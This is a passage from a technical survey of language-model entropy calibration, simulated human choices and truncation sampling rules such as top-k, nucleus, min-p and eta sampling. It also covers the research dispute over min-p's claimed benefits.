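Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, avoid the need for true probabilities by comparing a model's log-loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates. The two are equal if the learned distribution matches the human one. The researchers gave pretrained models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a programming solution, and let them continue.

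The models' entropy per token was well above their log-loss, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer. Their log-loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly. This is consistent with Zucchet and Linderman's equality between entropy and log-loss, which concerns prefixes from the training data. In generated text, the prefix consists more and more of the model's own output, including its mistakes.

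Model size made little difference for prose. In the newer families tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the excess entropy fell roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. At those rates, cutting the excess to a tenth would require a model about 700 times larger for code and about 50 million times larger for prose.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of derailment. In it, a generator occasionally produces an item that appeared only once in training, has no learned way to continue, and becomes much more random. If the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such an item after m training examples shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For their two prose datasets, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because larger samples keep adding new rare items.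 The predictions roughly match the measurements, though the researchers warn that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Some of this excess entropy may lie outside the tail, but the steady worsening over a passage is what one would expect if low-probability tokens sometimes throw off the model's later predictions. On this measure at least, the problem that LeBrun and colleagues found in small models persists in models two hundred times larger.

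Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They also use artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes on each of two languages. They measure collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution are identical. A model with twice the true collision probability effectively offers half as many choices. The models' collision probabilities were too high or too low, depending on the language and the starting point, and moved towards the true value with more data.

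They also prove that the error in collision probability is at most the square root of the forward KL. A model with a low enough loss therefore gets overall variety roughly right, but it can still be badly wrong about disasters, because collisions depend almost entirely on common outputs. Raising a disaster's probability from one in a billion to one in a million changes the collision probability by about two parts in a million.

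### Simulated human choices

The closest evidence on the behavioural tail comes from studies that have models answer surveys or play economic games and compare the answers with people's. These studies need sorting by whether the model is only pretrained, and so close to a pure imitator, or also tuned to be an assistant. (The literature calls a pretrained model a base model, which has nothing to do with a quantilizer's base distribution.)

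Studies of simulated respondents have mostly found too little variety. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls this a consistent finding in earlier work. In a shopping experiment, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models often ranked combinations of brand and promotion much as people did, but behaved as if nearly everyone would make the same choice. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models playing rock-paper-scissors had more stereotyped reactions than people, and many made the same kind of switch after more than 60% of their losses. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models with people in strategic games, where the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution.

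There are exceptions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that, across 43 models, answers to questions from a US census survey had systematically higher entropy than people's. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small tuned models on three large social surveys. Three of the models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and fine-tuning on enough real answers brought all four close to that level. On programming problems, some of the same four models were above the human level before fine-tuning and others were below it.

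Direct comparisons between pretrained and tuned models suggest that tuning causes much of the narrowing. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer distributions of 45 models with those of humans in 20 datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best pretrained model scored 15.9. But the pretrained models' distributions were read directly from their token probabilities, while the tuned models were asked to state percentages, so the two scores differ in method as well as in model.

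Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as human answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions tuning made the predictions worse. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because tuned models understand the task better but concentrate probability on too few answers.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured log-loss on a much larger collection of 25.9 million individual responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Pretrained models predicted the responses better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison, and newer pretrained models generally did better than older ones. The gap between pretrained and tuned models was small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations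 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Tuned models also picked the most common human response less often than the pretrained ones. This wouldn't happen if tuning only made models too confident in the right favourite, so Binz and colleagues conclude that reduced randomness can't be the only cause of the worse predictions.

In games, the result depends on whether the players have a history. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of pretrained and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They compared which model in each pair correlated more strongly with the human decisions.

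| Human decisions | Pretrained model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in the longer bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, tuned models did better in the first round and fell behind from the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches a model the behaviour that people approve of. Approved behaviour is a good guide to simple choices, but players with a history also bluff and retaliate. In theory, reward-based tuning multiplies each output's probability by a positive factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales, so conduct that raters dislike becomes rarer but keeps some probability.

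Less retaliation and deceit after tuning would be desirable in a quantilizer, but none of the three comparisons measures rare conduct. Correlation doesn't change if a model moves all its probabilities halfway towards 50%, which would turn a one-in-a-thousand choice into one in four. Rare events barely affect log-loss or total variation. Also, only 28 to 31 people answered each lottery question, so a choice that one person in a thousand would make usually doesn't appear in the human data.

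One result does concern conduct that people disapprove of. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models, all of them tuned, did extremely poorly on Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than if they had treated all answers as equally likely. So we can't rely on a tuned model to estimate how often people would scheme. Less variety in a model's ordinary choices also doesn't imply that rare harmful ones are gone. Angell and colleagues' safety-trained models still produced harmful answers when sampled thousands of times. The evidence favours pretrained models as imitators of people in extended interactions, the situations most like an agent's work, but almost none of it tests the tail of their behaviour.

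### What log-loss leaves out

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask a related question about good outputs: will a model produce a rare but excellent response if we let it try many times? This matters for Jermyn's version of a quantilizer, which relies on drawing many plans. They define a model's coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability, over responses drawn from the data distribution, that (true probability) / (model's probability) ≥ N

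The coverage profile is the share of real responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of their true probability. A low value is good, because such responses are unlikely to turn up in N tries. Forward KL is the average logarithm of the ratio of true probability to model probability, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is large. A few extreme cases can make the average very high, but the average can also look fine when such cases exist.

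These measures can rank the same models very differently, as with the three models from the earlier example, in which people choose A or B almost equally often and C one time in a thousand.

| | Forward KL | Human choices underestimated at least tenfold (Cov₁₀) | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (chooses C 20% of the time) | 0.22 | 0% | 200 times |
| Model 2 (almost always chooses A) | 1.61 | 49.95% | 10 times |
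| Model 3 (never chooses C) | infinite | 0.1% | 1.001 times |

Chen and colleagues use a case like Model 3 to show that log-loss can greatly overstate how bad a model is. The KL divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to one rare event, even though it covers everything else.

Long outputs create a similar gap. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of uncovered responses is at most KL / (ln N − 1), where KL is for the whole response. If a model loses 0.02 nats per token on a 500-token answer, or 10 nats in total, this bound guarantees 90% coverage only for N above about 7 × 10⁴³, which is too large to be useful. But their main theorem shows that if the class of models being trained contains the true distribution, maximum-likelihood training can achieve good coverage with an amount of data that doesn't explicitly depend on response length, even when the total KL is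 large. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to response length, but coverage didn't.

Log-loss can also make a model look better than it is. In the same task, KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether one of N attempts would succeed, and the checkpoint with the lowest KL wasn't the best one to use. The models were small, and the task was an artificial one for which the researchers could compute the true probabilities. With human text, neither KL nor coverage can be measured exactly, so Chen and colleagues have to use substitutes.

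Good coverage is reassuring only about a model's usefulness. Coverage reflects the real responses that a model underestimates but not the false ones that it overestimates, so Model 1 gets a perfect score. Model 1 is the best of the three to sample from repeatedly if C is a brilliant idea, but the worst if C is a catastrophe.

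## How do top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling cut the tail?

At each step, top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling keep the most likely tokens, set the probability of every other token to zero, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. They differ only in how they set the cutoff. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, nucleus sampling keeps the fewest tokens whose combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, and min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely one.

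### Why small errors matter in long outputs

A small chance of a bad token at each step adds up over a long text. If a model puts 1% of its probability on bad tokens at every step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. To lower that chance to 5%, the model would have to put less than 0.026% on bad tokens at each step.

One bad token does more harm when the model predicts poorly from the unfamiliar prefix that results. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) cuts the tail because its model's training data did not contain such mistakes. The smoothed 5-gram model of Hewitt and colleagues is the extreme case. It has no counts for a context that contains a misplaced word, so after one such word it practically never returns to producing English.

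A neural network can still use the rest of the prefix. Even so, when Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, plain sampling produced text with higher perplexity than human text under the same model. They describe the model as "confusing itself" by sampling too many unlikely tokens, which create a context that makes it hard to return to normal text.

Behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, trains a program to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions, much as a maximum-likelihood imitator does. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that if the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its expected total loss over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by an amount that grows as εT². The excess can grow this fast because an early mistake can take the copy into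 situations the demonstrator never faced, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. If the copy recovers within a few steps, the excess grows only in proportion to T.

When a model puts 1% of its probability on bad tokens at each of 200 steps, an average of 114 tokens are spoiled if the first bad token ruins itself and everything after it. The average is about 10 if each bad token spoils only itself and the next four.

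Language models seem to fall between these cases, but the evidence is indirect. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open chat models on 50 school mathematics problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions. He sampled without truncation and raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Seven models lost at most 10 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Either these models recover from an occasional unlikely token or they give the tail so little probability that they rarely draw from it, and the experiment can't show which.

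The other six models lost 17 to 38 points, and they look more like Ross and Bagnell's bad case. Many more of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't give more wrong answers. In a check of 152 responses from four models, every Llama-3.1-8B response that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 was degenerate text, whereas every one that hit it at 0.7 was coherent but too long. Counting only the responses that finished at 1.3, three of the six models were within a point of their accuracy under greedy decoding. Apparently, responses that went off track never recovered. Later training matters too, since Hermes-3, which starts from the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost half as much.

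Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested coding agents that run tens to a few hundred commands per task, where a single malformed command can end the attempt. They think of failure in long outputs as an accumulation of small sampling errors, each of which takes the model a bit further from familiar text. But this can't be the only cause, because their 16,000-token stories also got worse at temperature 1 under every truncation rule, including rules that usually kept just one or two tokens.

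### The three main rules

Write p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on for the next-token probabilities in descending order. If a rule keeps a set of tokens with retained mass Z, each kept token's new probability is its old one divided by Z. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, picture the result as a pruned tree. Every possible text is a path through the tree, and a text survives only if every one of its tokens survives. (This includes the end token. Hewitt and colleagues mention an earlier finding that truncation can give positive probability to texts that never end.)

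**Top-k** sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin introduced it in one paragraph of a paper mainly about a model that writes a premise and then a story based on it. They used k = 10 to generate 150-word stories. Their main alternative was beam search, which looks for a text with high overall probability, but it produced short, generic sentences.

The weakness of top-k is that it keeps a fixed number of candidates, while the right number changes from step to step. For example, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin's software split "can't" into "ca" and "n't", and in their stories the model occasionally wrote "ca" without "n't". Almost nothing else can sensibly follow "ca", but top-k with k = 10 always leaves nine alternatives. At the start of a sentence, where hundreds of words might fit, the same rule discards nearly all of them.

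**Nucleus sampling**, also called top-p, keeps the smallest number of tokens j for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j ≥ p

where p is usually 0.9 or 0.95. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it so that the set would grow and shrink with the model's uncertainty, and they found that it typically contained between one and a thousand tokens. The retained mass is never below p, so with p = 0.95 rescaling raises a token's probability by at most about 5%. Top-k has no such limit. If its k tokens have only a fifth of the probability between them, each becomes five times as likely as the model made it, including any bad ones.

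**Min-p** comes from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*. It takes the probability of the most likely token, multiplies it by a fixed fraction b, and keeps every token i that reaches the result:

p_i ≥ b × p₁

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a b between 0.05 and 0.1. A b of 0.1 removes tokens below 9% when the most likely token has a probability of 90%, and tokens below 0.2% when it has a probability of 2%. They note that contrastive decoding, a 2023 method that compares a strong model with a weak one, already included a similar cutoff.

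A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so min-p keeps tokens whose scores are close enough to the top score. A token that scores 2.3 below the top token is about a tenth as likely, so min-p with b = 0.1 keeps the tokens within about 2.3 of the top score. The rule doesn't limit how much total probability is removed. In figures published by Finlayson and colleagues, GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 43% after the prefix "Taylor", and the fourth most likely token has 2.1%. Min-p with b = 0.1 would cut every token below 4.3%, so it would keep at most three tokens and remove continuations such as "Hall", "Smith" and "Miller".

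### Other rules

Hewitt and colleagues proposed epsilon sampling, which keeps every token with a probability above a fixed ε, and eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when the model is uncertain. The eta threshold is the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution in nats. The term e^(−H) is the probability of each token in a uniform distribution with entropy H.

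*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2022) builds on research suggesting that people avoid words with much more or less information than listeners expect. A token's information is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy is the expected value of that information. The method ranks tokens by how close their information is to the entropy, then keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold τ.

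Unlike the other rules here, locally typical sampling can cut the most likely word. Suppose one word has a probability of 30% and 700 others have 0.1% each. The entropy is 5.2 nats. The most likely word has a surprisal of 1.2 nats and the others have 6.9 each, so the rule selects the others first because they are closer to the entropy. With τ = 0.2, one of the settings that Meister and colleagues tested, it keeps 200 of the rare words and drops the most likely one.

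More recent rules work on the scores before softmax. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the scores of irrelevant tokens as roughly Gaussian noise and keeps the tokens that stand out from it, which it defines as those scoring within n standard deviations of the top score. The standard deviation is taken over the scores of the whole vocabulary, and n is usually 1.

In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) object that tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens dominate that standard deviation, so it reflects little about the few tokens that matter. Min-k instead looks for a sharp drop in the sorted scores. It divides the drop from each token's score to the next by the token's position in the ranking, and cuts where the result is largest. Without this division, drops deep in the tail could set the cutoff, and in their tests this let in noise. A fallback keeps extra tokens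 when the highest and lowest scores are very close together.

### The rules on two distributions

Two invented distributions over 50,000 tokens show how the rules differ. In the peaked one, four good tokens have probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004, and the remaining 0.006 is spread evenly over 49,996 junk tokens. In the flat one, 200 good tokens have a probability of 0.0045 each, and the remaining 0.10 is spread evenly over 49,800 junk tokens.

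| Rule | Peaked: good / junk tokens kept | Flat: good / junk tokens kept | Chance of drawing junk, peaked | Chance of drawing junk, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 4 / 49,996 | 200 / 49,800 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4 / 46 | 50 / 0 | 0.0006% | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 200 / 24,900 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
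| Eta, ε = 0.0003 | 4 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 200 / 24,900 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-k | 1 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling does worst on the flat distribution. The 200 good tokens have a total probability of only 0.90, so it must include half the junk to reach 0.95. If one step in ten is this flat and the rest are harmless, a 200-token text still has a 65% chance of containing junk. On the peaked distribution, the most likely token alone exceeds 0.95, so nucleus sampling cuts three good tokens, one of which has a 2% chance of coming next.

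On the flat distribution, top-k cuts too much, dropping 150 good words and raising the other 50 from 0.45% to 2% each. The 46 junk tokens it keeps in the peaked distribution together come up only about six times in a million draws, partly because the example spreads the junk evenly. In a real model, the 46 tokens ranked just after the sensible ones have far more than an average share of the tail's probability.

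Min-p keeps only one token in the peaked case, but exactly the 200 good tokens in the other. Epsilon and eta sampling keep those 200 and also all four good tokens in the peaked case. But the example is easy for them because every good token is far more probable than every junk token, so a wide range of thresholds would separate the two groups. After the single word "The", nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand words. The possible continuation "poet" has a probability of about 0.0035% in GPT-2 XL, so epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.03% cuts it along with thousands of others.

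Min-k's result on the flat distribution is fragile. If one of the 200 good words had a probability of 0.0047 instead of 0.0045, min-k would keep only that word. Min-k divides each drop in score by its position, so the drop of about 0.04 after the first word is unchanged, while the drop of 7.7 from the good words to the junk, at position 200, shrinks to slightly less than 0.04. The fallback doesn't prevent this, because the highest and lowest scores are too far apart to trigger it.

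### What temperature does to the cutoff

Dividing every score by the temperature T is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it.

Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail without any truncation. At 0.7, junk's share of the probability in the flat distribution falls from 10% to 0.4%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 then keeps 191 of the good words and no junk, whereas at temperature 1 it kept 24,900 junk tokens. But a low temperature also exaggerates the differences in probability among good words. Holtzman and colleagues cite earlier findings that lowering the temperature improves quality but reduces diversity.

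Raising the temperature moves probability into the tail, and some truncation rules limit this effect much better than others. At temperature 2, the favourite's probability in the peaked distribution falls from 96% to about 5%, and the junk's total rises from 0.6% to 93%. Nucleus sampling then keeps about 47,000 junk tokens in each distribution. Top-k keeps the same 50 tokens in the peaked distribution as before, but the 46 junk tokens among them now have a combined probability of 1.2%, roughly two thousand times what it was.

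Min-p's cutoff also loosens as temperature rises. When temperature is applied first, min-p keeps the tokens whose original probability was at least b to the power T times the most likely token's. With a b of 0.1, the cutoff is therefore 0.01 times the top probability at temperature 2 and 0.001 times at temperature 3. At temperature 2, min-p keeps three tokens in the peaked distribution and the 200 good words in the flat one, with no junk in either. In the flat distribution, the junk stays excluded until a temperature of about 3.35, when the whole vocabulary passes the cutoff at once.

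Nguyen and colleagues give a real example, a description of a rainbow that breaks off after the words "dispersion of". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, so min-p with b = 0.1 would keep only "light". At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and "sunlight" rises to 8.1%, so min-p keeps both but narrowly excludes "water", at 3.4%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 at this temperature keeps "water", "moisture" and many other tokens.

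Top-nσ and min-k keep the same tokens at every temperature. Dividing all the scores by the temperature scales their gaps, standard deviation and range by the same factor, so the cutoff falls between the same two tokens. Temperature affects only how the kept tokens share the probability. Tang and colleagues see this as separating two decisions that other rules mix together: which tokens are acceptable and how randomly to choose among them.

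Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that each rule kept as ten models wrote stories. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the median from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and from 1 to 14 for min-p with b = 0.1. The median for top-nσ stayed at 1. P-less, another rule from 2026, keeps each token whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws match. La Rosa lists it among the rules that temperature doesn't affect, but Roush and colleagues measured a rise from 1 token to 21. Their measurement is right for software that applies temperature first, because flattening the probabilities changes the chance of a match.

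For nucleus sampling, min-p and every other rule that sets its cutoff from probabilities, it matters whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running models, apply temperature first. Another, llama.cpp, truncates first by default, so it keeps the tokens it would keep at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chooses. Two people can therefore use the same model, rule, cutoff setting and temperature, yet one may sample from two tokens and the other from tens of thousands. The difference is small at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa puts typical defaults between 0.6 and 1.0, and reversing the order at 0.7 and 1.0 changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

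### What theory promises

Hewitt and colleagues model a learned distribution as the human distribution plus a little near-uniform noise, and derive two principles from this model. One, the principle of absolute probability, is that a truncation rule shouldn't cut a token whose probability is too high to come from noise alone. If noise makes up at most 20% of the mixture and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, noise can give a token a probability of only about four in a million, or slightly more if the noise isn't quite even. Any token above that level must get part of its probability from the human distribution.

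The principle of relative probability applies when every possible next token is unlikely, as after "The". A rule should then cut a token only if its probability is also low compared with the rest of the distribution. This follows from the third assumption, which limits the probability of a pure-noise token to α × e^(−H), where H here is the entropy of the human distribution.

Nucleus sampling violates the absolute principle. After "My name", GPT-2 XL gives "is" a probability of 96% and "'s" 3.2%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 and min-p with b = 0.1 both cut "'s", even though its probability is about eight thousand times what noise could explain. Epsilon sampling satisfies the absolute principle if its threshold is low enough, but it violates the relative one, because a fixed threshold removes thousands of reasonable words after "The". Eta sampling uses the smaller of two thresholds to satisfy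 both principles.

If the assumptions hold and the constants are known, a threshold at the smaller of the two limits is guaranteed to remove every token that people would never use, and any lower threshold could let one through. Hewitt and colleagues measure the trade-off with a weighted sum of two errors: how much of the human probability a rule cuts, and how much probability it leaves on tokens people never use. Their threshold is best when the second error is weighted much more heavily than the first.

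Nobody knows the constants or the human entropy, so eta sampling uses the model's entropy instead, and Hewitt and colleagues chose ε by generating text at several settings and comparing it automatically with human text. For epsilon sampling, the best thresholds for the four sizes of GPT-2 were between 0.0003 and 0.0009, which is 75 to 225 times the limit of four in a million. Either the best-performing rule cuts many tokens that people use, or the noise in GPT-2 is much less even than the theory assumes, or quite possibly both.

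Finlayson and colleagues prove a similar guarantee without assuming that the errors are uniform noise. They use their bound described earlier, which applies to a model that never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ. Such a model assigns a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ) to any token whose true probability is zero, so a rule that keeps only tokens above that level excludes all of these tokens. The result applies to any rule that amounts to a threshold at each step, including top-k, nucleus and min-p, provided that the threshold never falls below that level.

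That condition is hard to meet. For a threshold of 0.0003, δ must also be about 0.0003, so the model must give every token at least 99.97% of its true probability. LeBrun and colleagues' small models, which underestimated the probability of most new sentences, fell far short of this. A looser δ of 0.05 requires a threshold of 4.9%, which would cut all 200 good words in the flat distribution, so the program would have to fall back on the single most likely token. Some rules change their threshold from step to step, and Finlayson and colleagues regard these as guesses about where the model's errors are smaller.

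A threshold also can't remove a bad token without removing every good token that is less probable. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives the fragment "Sw" 0.22% and the surname "Hanson" 0.17%. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" scores highly because the model represents it much as it represents "Swift". Their rule uses the softmax bottleneck and can keep "Hanson" while rejecting "Sw". If training has brought the model to the lowest loss that its output layer allows, the true distribution must satisfy a set of linear equations that the model's own distribution also satisfies. The rule keeps a token only if every distribution that satisfies these equations and is close enough to the model's gives that token a probability above zero.

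Checking this exactly took more than a minute per token, even with commercial software. Keeping only about 20 of the roughly 1,000 equations cut the time to about a second per check. The average per generated token was a tenth of a second, because the most likely tokens don't need checking. The guarantee now depends on the model being at its minimum loss for the given prefix, which real training only approximates.

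All these proofs concern whether a token's true probability is above zero. Typos, insults and fraudulent payment instructions all meet that condition because people write them. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution of a natural language is unclear, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. If any token might occasionally follow any prefix in internet text, then no token has a true probability of zero and the guarantee excludes nothing.

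The guarantee extends from tokens to whole texts because a product of positive numbers is positive, but that product can be extremely small. With the biased coin from earlier, top-k, nucleus and min-p at the settings in the table all keep both heads and tails at every flip, so they don't change the tiny probability of a hundred tails in a row. Hewitt and colleagues say it is very difficult to work out which kinds of sequence any truncation rule, including their own, excludes.

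The bookkeeper's email about the 400-euro invoice raises the same difficulty. After "Please transfer the", the word "full" is natural because the sentence could continue with "amount of the invoice". After "full", the word "balance" is natural too, since people often write about the full balance due. The email becomes dangerous only with the words "of the account", which are quite likely after "Please transfer the full balance".

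## Does truncation improve the output, and what is lost?

Truncation made the language models of 2019 to 2022 write much better text than they did when sampled in full. At ordinary temperatures, the choice of truncation rule seems to matter little as long as the rule is tuned. At high temperatures the rules differ enormously, but mainly in how much damage they prevent. Truncation also removes some rare words, names and facts that the model had right, and a later model trained only on the truncated text can't recover them.

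### The early evidence

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages and compared the continuations with human text. They measured the perplexity of both under the same model. The aim is to match the perplexity of human text, not minimize it, because people often choose words that the model gives a low probability.

| | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
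|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Loops are hard to leave because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Plain sampling rarely produces loops, but its text drifts off topic. Its continuation of a story about stranded whales included a made-up animal called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling produced a better continuation, though the text seemed to mix up whales and birds.

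The HUSE scores combine the model's probabilities with ratings from 20 people for each of 200 passages per method. The truncated methods at first scored close to zero, even though people liked the text, because a truncated sampler gives most of the vocabulary zero probability at each step, which makes its output easy to distinguish from human text. The researchers therefore mixed the full distribution back in with a weight of 10% before scoring, so the 0.97 is the score for this mixture rather than for nucleus sampling alone.

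In this table, top-k does badly with k = 40 but almost as well as nucleus sampling with k = 640. Holtzman and colleagues still preferred nucleus sampling, because a large k made the likelihood of the text vary a lot between passages, which they took as a sign of incoherence. But raising k from 40 to 640 changes the results in the table far more than switching from k = 640 to nucleus sampling.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, found that under heavy truncation (a low k or p) the perplexity of the text falls as the text grows, until it repeats itself, while under light truncation (a high k or p) perplexity rises until the text becomes incoherent. Mirostat avoids both problems by adjusting k during generation to keep perplexity near a target.

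To test for loops, Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each five more times. With GPT-2 Large, 47% of continuations from nucleus sampling kept repeating, compared with 26% for eta sampling and 23% for epsilon sampling. When the model gives one token a high probability, nucleus sampling often keeps only that token, and in a loop that token continues the repetition.

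They also compared the rules using MAUVE, an automatic score that falls if generated texts are less varied than human ones or unlike them. They tuned each rule on separate data, then had four sizes of GPT-2 write up to 1,024 words from each of 5,000 openings.

| MAUVE score | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.373 | 0.882 |
| Nucleus | 0.917 | 0.944 |
| Locally typical | 0.906 | 0.939 |
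| Epsilon | 0.918 | 0.941 |
| Eta | 0.920 | 0.942 |

Truncation of any kind improves the smaller model's output a lot and the larger model's moderately. The differences between truncation rules are tiny.

People did notice a difference in long documents. Hewitt and colleagues showed raters the first 35 tokens of a document and two possible endings of 70 tokens, and asked which more plausibly came from the same document. In the larger of two studies, with 294 judgments, raters chose eta sampling 159 times and nucleus sampling 118 times, and called the rest equal (p = 0.014). The smaller study also compared each method with real endings. Raters preferred the human ending to nucleus sampling by 56 to 43 and to eta sampling by 53 to 42, so the two methods did almost equally well against human text. But 100 judgments per pair are too few to support a firm conclusion.

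### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and it was the 18th highest-scoring submission.

The min-p paper's strongest evidence is from high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.9% with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, min-p (b = 0.05) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) both scored 80.4%. At temperature 1.5, min-p scored 67.3% and nucleus sampling 48.4%. At temperature 2, min-p scored 32.2% and nucleus sampling 0.1%. (The scores reported for b = 0.1 are identical for this model and a smaller Llama at temperatures 1.5, 2 and 3, which is probably a copying error.)

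At temperature 3, min-p kept Mistral 7B coherent enough to name an option on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, but it didn't preserve much scientific knowledge. The model scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with nucleus sampling. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

Schaeffer (2025), in the blog post *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, traces the challenge, which came from Stanford, to a doctoral student who had liked min-p and spent three months trying to improve on it. The student came to feel that all the rules were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reviewed the original evidence in a paper of the same name.

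They began with the human ratings, for which participants read stories by Llama 3 70B and scored them from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The original paper reported scores only for min-p and nucleus sampling. It left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, without comment.

The paper had said that min-p scored higher "across all settings", but it cited a single t-test that pooled all the settings, which can show only that min-p was better on average. Half of the pooled data came from a "low diversity" condition that used nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever that token has at least a 10% chance. This is close to greedy decoding, so the three sample stories were much alike and scored 2.4 for diversity at temperature 1. Min-p scored 5.8, and plain sampling scored 7.1.

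Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the "high diversity" condition, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods on both scores at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 0.05 level. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because running many tests makes false positives more likely. Only min-p's higher quality than plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. The correction is conservative, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists, but the results still undermine the claim that min-p was better everywhere. Every participant also rated the same three stories for each setting, so the scores partly reflect those particular stories.

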